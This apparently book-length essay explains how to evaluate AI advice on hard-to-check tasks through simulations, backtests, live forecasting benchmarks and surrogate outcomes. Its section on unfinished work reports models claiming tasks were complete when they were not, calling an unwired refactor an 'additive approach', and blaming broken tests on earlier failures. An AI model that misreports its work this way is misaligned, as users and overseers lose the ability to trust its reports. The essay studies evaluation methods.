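Even after a model improves from 50 to 80 per cent on each part of a memo, a board would still reject about nine in ten of its memos. A further rise to 95 per cent would make most of them usable, and the ability to write them would seem to have appeared suddenly.

The calculation shows only that progress could be hidden. A model stuck at 70 per cent would produce the same series of rejected memos. To distinguish hidden progress from no progress, someone has to score each part separately over several generations of models. An analyst can do this for the memo's count of Polish employers, but not for its forecast of sales in the eighth year. The scores for the other nine parts would not show whether the forecasts were improving at all.

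### Unfinished work and inflated reports

A model with the necessary abilities may still not use them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). By "misaligned" he means that the models often don't really try to do what users want. He reports that on large or hard-to-check tasks, they leave parts undone, claim to have finished and play down problems. They often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade. His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in automated systems that ran unsupervised for long periods.

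In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

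That reply suggests that the model could detect the gap and that inability was only part of the problem. Greenblatt says he can't always separate lack of effort from lack of skill, but he suspects that training is mainly to blame. If graders can't tell whether a difficult task is complete, an answer that only looks complete can earn the same reward as one that is. In that case, training rewarded good memos less reliably than correct code, and the model may have learned to put less effort into memos.

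Having another model review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the work was finished because of how the first model had written it up. Greenblatt estimates that instructions and reviews tailored to his own tasks solved about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of another.

Some people who replied to his post dispute how general the problem is. An employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was more common than he had thought, but said that Greenblatt's way of using the models causes it more than most uses do. He added that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't scheme against their developers. Another person reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at completing entire tasks.

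Other users described similar failures. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed the test had already been failing. The head of an AI security company reported that when a model finds no security flaw, it tends to list harmless features as problems, such as the lack of a login on a service meant to be public. A lawyer who asks for the risks in a sound clause might get a similar list.

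Greenblatt gives a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he saw will be greatly reduced within a year. He thinks similar problems will very probably persist in tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it, as with the market-entry memo.

Greenblatt's post is an experienced user's account, not a controlled comparison. The tasks that were hard to check were often also long and difficult, so he can't separate the effects of these three traits. A firm could more directly test the effect of how checkable the work is by hiding checkable work inside a task that is otherwise hard to check. For example, it could ask for a memo based on 40 customer interviews, then check the memo's account of ten of them against the transcripts. If the model has skipped or misreported some of those ten, the firm has reason to doubt the parts it can't check. If the model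 handled all ten correctly, that would be weaker evidence that the rest is sound, because Greenblatt found that models mostly skip the parts whose completion is hardest to see.

### Good engineering and poor judgement in the same project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed both kinds of work within single projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differs from the data a model is meant to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded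 the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers did step in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

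The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents soon gave up their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few detection methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which one author called "a huge leap".

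The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped with the authors'. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Stopping early with money left resembles the low effort that Greenblatt describes, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Failure on hard-to-check work therefore doesn't always involve overselling, since these agents planned their research badly but reported it honestly.

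The study also gives some support to the idea of hidden progress, because extended reasoning improved the model's papers without changing the verdict. In trial runs with extended reasoning switched off, the papers were so much worse that the researchers did not send them to the authors.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared. They plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better. For now, a board has reason to treat a model's skill at building a financial spreadsheet as weak evidence that it chose the right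 assumptions.

### What sets the score in a simulation

A simulation gives the board a result without an eight-year wait. It can also show the result of the option not taken, because the board can run the same simulated market with and without the subsidiary. But someone has to decide how the simulated customers, judges or patients respond, and the score depends on those decisions.

| Simulation | What sets the score | What may differ in reality |
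|---|---|---|
| Business | The designers' rules for demand, costs and competitors | Customers and rivals do things the rules leave out |
| Mock dispute | The person or model playing the judge | The real judge gives weight to other things |
| Wargame | Umpires, or a points scale for each action | Real governments react differently |
| Patient | An answer that doctors have agreed on for each case | Patients leave out symptoms or ignore advice |

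Suppose the designers of a simulated payroll-software market assume that a 10 per cent price cut raises sales by 20 per cent. Revenue in the simulation rises by 8 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If the same cut would raise sales by only 5 per cent in the real Polish market, revenue there would fall by 5.5 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. A model that recommends the cut would look good in the simulation but lose the company money. Running the simulation 10,000 times would not expose the error, since every run uses the same assumption.

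Vending-Bench, a business simulation Andon Labs published in 2025, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, then scores it by the value of its cash and stock at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. Later that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. The two tests used different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the simulation left out one cause of the shop's losses because its customers could not haggle.

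In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an imaginary war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges, varying the precedents and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent and was hardly affected by sympathy, while the human judges had done the opposite. The supplier's lawyer could rehearse her case for the liability cap before an AI judge, but she might learn to rely too much on precedent and think too little about how a human judge will see the small business that lost its data.

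Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a 2024 wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models sometimes chose more aggressive actions than the human teams, and their choices changed significantly with the details of the scenario. A company that uses models to play its competitors might therefore prepare for a price war that real managers would avoid. Newer models may behave differently, but the company would need a similar comparison to find out.

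### Real people and simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a simulation predicts real use. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

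Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. They also gave the full cases directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient in 300 conversations.

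| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models chose the best course of action no more often than people using their normal methods. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher among those using their normal methods.

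Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

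Simulated patients did better than people, and their scores hardly showed which cases people would find difficult. If they had, the simulation could still have been useful despite its higher scores. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another for choosing the course of action, people scored only about 3.3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's scores for all three models. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten chose the best course of action or none did.

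Exam questions were no better a guide. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from a medical licensing test that covered the same conditions. In several instances, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the corresponding case right.

The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Participants were imagining an illness, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more or less careful. The study measured whether people's answers matched those the doctors had agreed on, not whether the doctors' advice improved anyone's health.

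Simulated users can still expose faults early. If a model gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient who reports every symptom, its developer can correct the fault before any real patient receives such advice. Scale AI argues for also training models in realistic simulated environments, including its own. A model trained that way could learn to exploit whatever the simulation gets wrong, such as patients who always answer its questions fully.

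A legal AI company could run the same kind of experiment as Bean and colleagues by giving small-business owners a fictional contract and facts about their firm, letting them ask the model for advice, and having lawyers assess what they decide to sign. An owner who doesn't realise that insurance matters may never mention the £5 million policy, and a test that gives the model all the facts would miss that failure.

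## Testing on past cases and on forecasts

Testers can score a model against real events instead of rules chosen by a simulation's designers. A backtest uses past cases, so it takes only days. In a *prospective test*, the model predicts events that have not happened yet, so testers have to wait for the results, but the results cannot have leaked to the model beforehand.

### How to run a backtest

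Suppose a law firm wants to know how well a model predicts whether courts will enforce liability caps. It has files on 60 disputes that courts have since decided. The firm would go through five steps:

1. Fix a date for each dispute, such as the day the client had to decide whether to settle.
2. Rebuild the file as it stood on that date, with the evidence and law of the time and nothing later.
3. Remove the parties' names and anything else that could give away the result.
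4. Collect the model's answers and freeze them before anyone compares them with the rulings.
5. Score the answers.

The second step takes the most care. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a statistical model that forecasts how a lawsuit will end and makes a new forecast at each filing. The researchers removed the document that recorded the ending and everything filed on or after its date. They calculated judges' and law firms' past records only from cases that had finished before the lawsuit in question began. They trained the model on the 80 per cent of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest, about 20,000.

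For the fourth step, the firm can publish a *hash* of the answer file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The client can later use it to check that the firm did not change the answers after looking up the rulings.

### Scoring three forecasts of court rulings

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the model made these forecasts:

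| Dispute | Stated chance that the court enforces the cap | Ruling | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | Enforced | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Second | 70% | Refused | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Third | 20% | Refused | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.18** |

A model that always gave 50 per cent would score 0.25. Most of this model's penalty comes from the second dispute, where it gave a fairly high probability to the wrong outcome.

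A model can rank cases usefully but give poor probabilities, and even a good forecaster may not help the client. This model ranked the disputes perfectly, because it gave the highest probability to the cap that the court enforced. Probabilities of 99, 98 and 97 per cent in the same order would have ranked them just as well, but the Brier score would have been 0.63. Checking calibration takes many more cases, because the firm has to compare the stated probabilities with how often courts enforced the caps. Whether a forecast is useful depends on the decision the client faces. If the supplier would settle unless its chance of winning was above 95 per cent, none of the three forecasts would have changed what it did.

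A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 per cent to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her favourites won instead of one in ten, but her forecast is more informative. She also gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

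The Brier score has its own weakness, since rare events hardly affect it. Suppose half the questions are even chances and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the rest scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, and lower scores count as better. A supplier worried about one ruinous lawsuit would still prefer the first forecaster.

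### How results leak into a backtest

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question can be scored because she died in 2022. But a model that knows it is 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have been confirmed yet.

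The law firm could make the same mistake by asking whether customers who signed contracts in 2023 will sue within six years. In 2026, the answer is settled only for contracts where the customer has already sued. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, were trivial for a forecaster who knew when the test took place.

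Questions written afterwards from news reports are also a problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such collection, even weak classifiers answered more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

A search tool can also reveal later events. Pages are sometimes edited while their stated date stays the same. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they found a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. A search engine's ranking can reveal later events even when every page is old. Results for "wuhan" from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search of the supplier's old emails might likewise rank first the message that later decided the lawsuit.

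Testers often rely on a model's cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends, but developers publish that date as a guide for users and don't guarantee it. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When researchers told it that the date was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. The researchers advise leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events tested, or using only events after the model's release.

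Comparing scores before and after the training date does not reliably reveal leakage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) made this comparison on prediction-market questions and found that Brier scores differed by less than 0.03 for every Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on later events (0.186 compared with 0.196). But the most heavily traded events were harder for these models than the least traded ones only after the training date, so the models may have remembered the famous earlier events. A backtest on famous court cases would carry a greater risk of leakage than one on obscure disputes.

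### A backtest on 21 start-ups

In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) reports a small backtest of strategic advice. His system, RouteCast, ranks business plans. AI models can propose plans and extract facts from the evidence, but a fixed program calculates each plan's score, so persuasive writing can't change it directly. He is developing a commercial version.

The test used companies that joined the American start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. Manchuliantsau rebuilt descriptions of them from public material, using archived web pages where he could. He removed names, web addresses, investors and obvious brand clues, then froze the scores before adding the companies' outcomes. He excluded five of the 26 companies because their outcomes were mixed, which left six successes and 15 failures.

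He measured ranking by *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Six successes and 15 failures make 90 pairs, so multiplying an AUC by 90 gives the number of pairs in the right order.

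| Method | AUC | Pairs in the right order | 95% interval for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteCast | 0.756 | 68 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| AI judge, identities hidden | 0.678 | 61 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| AI judge, identities shown | 0.761 | 68.5 | 0.515 to 0.944 |
| Simple fixed formula | 0.700 | 63 | 0.406 to 0.948 |

One company can change these figures a lot. RouteCast ranked a local-delivery company, one of the two biggest successes, above only three of the 15 failures. If it had ranked that company first, 80 pairs would have been in the right order and the AUC would have risen to 0.889. That increase is larger than any gap in the table. The intervals are wide for this reason, and RouteCast's runs from slightly worse than guessing to almost perfect.

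Two methods may differ in quality even when their intervals overlap, especially if both rank the same companies. A paired test, which measures the difference between the methods across repeated resamples of the companies, would be more sensitive than comparing intervals. Manchuliantsau did not run one on these three scores, so his data do not support ranking RouteCast, the blinded judge and the informed judge.

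The AI judge scored higher when identities were shown, which may have been due to leakage if the model already knew which companies became famous. Hiding the names may not have prevented this, since the published case table marks four of the six successes as recognized but only two of the 15 failures.

Manchuliantsau also tested splitting each plan into stages and giving each stage a probability, but this did not measurably improve the ranking. Multiplying the probabilities gave an AUC of 0.333, worse than guessing, because ambitious plans have more stages and so a smaller product. He found that leaving out a risky stage could also raise a plan's score. If the Polish memo lists three steps with a 70 per cent chance each, the product is 34 per cent. Leaving out the step of certifying the software would raise it to 49 per cent.

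### Forecasts made before the results existed

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided leakage in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* by testing predictions about fundraising campaigns that were still running. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays towards new products. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, AI models read summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in each pair would raise more money. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair in both orders. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the campaigns closed.

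For comparison, 346 people with management experience judged the same pairs, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera and without technology. The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured by own top five |
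|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

Gemini clearly beat the managers on rank correlation. Its lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), although the paper describes the models as substantially better than both groups. Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so its result probably owes something to luck. In a second round with 26 projects, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models again did well.

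The campaigns raised between $10 and $481,926, so anyone investing in them needs above all to find the few big successes. The last column shows that the managers did this well, although they ranked the whole list poorly. A firm that chose its adviser by rank correlation would have picked the investor and captured less of the money.

Csaszar and colleagues also compared models' forecasting with their scores on standard AI tests. The board would like to judge its memo from such scores. Across 19 models, scores on a programming benchmark explained 9 per cent of the variation in rank correlation, which was not statistically significant. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, explained 32 per cent.

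These results arrived within weeks and measured money pledged rather than profit. Each project's summary also had the same layout, whereas a board considering Poland has to decide for itself which facts matter.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench continuously tests AI forecasters on events whose outcomes are not yet known. Epoch AI notes that this prevents the answers from being in the training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The benchmark compares the models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

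Early in 2026, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, a first for AI. Finding no statistically significant difference does not prove equality, and the institute claims only likely parity.

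The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a single old set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same weakness as a caveat.

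A second objection is that a model given a market's current price can copy it and appear as accurate as the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared ForecastBench entries with the prices they received. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 forecasters would pass a 5 per cent test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, so this criticism applies to both. Copying a good market is harmless for the board's purposes, but no market exists for its Polish subsidiary.

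*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and new limits on data centres. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

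Winning a large forecasting contest depends partly on gambling. A forecaster who treats one uncertain election as settled, and bases every related answer on it, may finish first or far down the table, while a careful one finishes near the top without winning. Three AIs finished in the top five, which makes a lucky bet a less likely explanation, unless their underlying models all led to the same bet. The human entrants may not have been the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches.

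The Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench has a similar limit because, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, short-term questions resolve first. Backtests can't easily measure performance on longer forecasts. Testing an eight-year forecast today would require a model with no information from after 2018, and current models are trained on more recent data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an AI stripped of all knowledge of modern events as the dream test for long-range forecasting.

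### Predicting court decisions

Court rulings are public, which makes them easier to forecast and score than private business results. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on 15 years of material from the US Supreme Court and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model correctly predicted 74 per cent of the justices' votes and 82 per cent of the case results.

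The second figure should be compared with the roughly 70 per cent accuracy that a program could achieve by always predicting reversal, since the Supreme Court overturns about that share of the decisions it reviews. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the following term. They found the models surprisingly accurate on some aspects of the decisions, but concluded that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

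A Supreme Court term contains only about 60 argued cases. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, chance could easily put its score for one term between 70 and 90 per cent. A single case is much weaker evidence. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which three commercial legal products simulated the Court's ruling in *Chatrie*, a pending case about phone-location warrants. Three correct predictions would have been little more evidence than one, because they all concerned the same case.

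A model can also predict the right result for a bad reason, which matters to a lawyer who has to argue the case. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) therefore assesses predictions and reasoning separately. Models forecast the outcomes of 30 recent cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and law students and AI judges rated the reasoning behind each forecast.

A record like Stiglitz's would be indirect evidence at best for the supplier. Nine known justices decide Supreme Court cases after extensive public argument, whereas a judge not yet assigned would decide the dispute over the cap, on facts that have not occurred. The firm's backtest on 60 disputes would be more relevant, but only for clients who end up in court.

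### Training on events that have since happened

The same records can supply training rewards. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) extended reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to forecasting. They based the rewards on the eventual outcome instead of a test suite, which DeepSeek had used. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells data of this kind.

Each training question has a cutoff date. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which uses the same set-up, gives this example: would the Trump administration announce an end to its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026? The model receives only news articles published by 15 January, reasons about them and states a probability. A separate model, which has no access to the forecast, reads later articles and determines whether the event happened.

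The result then becomes a reward through the *log score*:

reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the stated probability and y is again 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. As in DeepSeek's training, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, here for four forecasts. Suppose the event happens:

| Forecast | Reward | Compared with the average of −0.69 |
|---|---|---|
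| 90% | −0.11 | +0.59 |
| 70% | −0.36 | +0.33 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.92 |

Training makes the reasoning behind the first two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the last less likely. On any one question this can reward overconfidence, because the boldest correct forecast always scores best. Over many questions it rewards probabilities that match how often events happen, because a model that gives 90 per cent to events that happen only 60 per cent of the time will score very badly on the 40 per cent that don't happen.

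Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with cutoffs up to January 2025. They tested it on questions from February onwards, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Metaculus questions | Brier score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
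| Untrained model seven times the size | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The Brier score improved by 27 per cent, but from a poor starting point, since always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. On 500 questions that the researchers generated themselves, the score improved less, from 0.243 to 0.198.

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so a strict rule of testing only on events after release would exclude part of the test period. Leakage probably explains little of the gain, because the model had been exposed to the same material before the additional training and barely beat a constant guess.

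Paleka and colleagues had warned of a subtler problem with such training. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it can use that fact to answer a question later in training about who won the primaries, and is then rewarded for remembering events instead of forecasting them. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but trains the model to forecast only a short way ahead. Turtel and colleagues' questions covered periods of days to several weeks. A developer could collect thousands of similar questions about court hearings or company results, but they would reward the model for predicting events, not for writing the kind of clause the supplier asked for.

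### "If you choose B, profits will rise"

A forecast about the tariffs on Indian imports could be checked because they would end or continue regardless of what the forecaster said. A strategy memo might instead contain a forecast that profits will rise if the company enters Poland. If the board decides not to enter, there will be no result to compare with the forecast. Similarly, when a defendant is jailed, no record shows whether they would have returned to court.

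A *conditional forecast* states the probability of one event if another happens, such as a 40 per cent chance of profit by the third year if a company enters a new market. Prediction markets handle these by refunding all bets when the condition fails. A tester with forecasts for many companies could score only the forecasts for companies that did enter.

Even a perfect score would not show that entering Poland caused the profit. Suppose the company's profits have a 70 per cent chance of rising next year if the Polish economy is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, whether or not the company enters. The board will enter if the economy is strong and stay out if it is weak. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 70 per cent chance of rising profits if the company enters and 30 per cent if it stays out. Both would prove well calibrated, but a board that read them as advice would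 wrongly conclude that entering raises the chance of rising profits by 40 percentage points.

Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem in politics. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy can follow an opposition victory that did nothing to cause it. One remedy is to include such causes in the condition, for example by comparing entry with staying out when the economy is strong in both cases. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. In the Polish example, the remedy would give the right answer, 70 per cent with or without entry, but nobody could score the forecast for staying out, because this board always enters when the economy is strong.

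AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the condition. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten a year later expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which a board cannot do with a real decision. As with any simulation, though, success in the game would be little evidence that a model can predict how Polish customers will behave.

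In the meantime, the board can score the parts of the memo that do not depend on its choice. The memo may rely on forecasts that the government will change the payroll-tax rules by June, or that wages will rise by 6 per cent this year. Both forecasts can be checked whether or not the company enters, perhaps early enough for the board to reconsider. If the model gets many such forecasts wrong, the board has a reason to doubt its conclusion, but getting them right would not show that it can predict what the subsidiary would earn.

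## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

After a company enters Poland, its board can look at the first months of sales, just as a doctor checks a patient's blood pressure years before any stroke. Such early measures, called surrogates, let people judge advice sooner, but only if the surrogate and the late outcome change together when someone acts on the advice. Medicine has the longest experience with surrogates, including some that badly misled doctors.

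### What makes a surrogate valid

A measurement can predict an outcome and still be useless as a surrogate for it, because changing the measurement may not change the outcome. For example, grey hair predicts strokes because both become more common with age, but dyeing it does not prevent strokes.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. As the review *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome as well. His main criterion is

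P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate, W is the treatment and the vertical bar means "given". If we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their outcome. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. It must also be related to the outcome.

Suppose that 4 per cent of patients with controlled blood pressure have a stroke within ten years, compared with 8 per cent of other patients. A drug raises the share with controlled pressure from 50 to 75 per cent. If the criterion holds, the rate within each group stays the same on the drug, and the overall stroke rate falls from 6 to 5 per cent. If the drug also damages blood vessels, patients with controlled pressure may have more strokes on the drug than without it, and the overall rate would then be higher than the predicted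 5 per cent.

Researchers can't check the criterion without the late outcomes they hoped to avoid waiting for. A marker that meets the criterion for one treatment may also fail it for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* points out. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

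### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and raised deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. Its researchers took patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

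The researchers stopped giving the two drugs in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, although the drugs were meant to prevent such deaths. Doctors who tracked only the extra beats would have considered the treatment a success. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the researchers also ended a follow-up trial of a third drug because of higher mortality.

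A treatment can improve a surrogate measure but worsen the outcome, even though better surrogate values normally go with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, as defined in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*.

A surrogate can mislead when the treatment also causes harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. A cancer drug, for example, may shrink tumours but also poison the patient. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that if the risk of lethal poisoning rises in step with the benefit, smaller tumours may bring no gain in survival. In other cases, the surrogate is only a sign of the real danger. Extra heartbeats may indicate a damaged heart, but suppressing them does not repair the damage.

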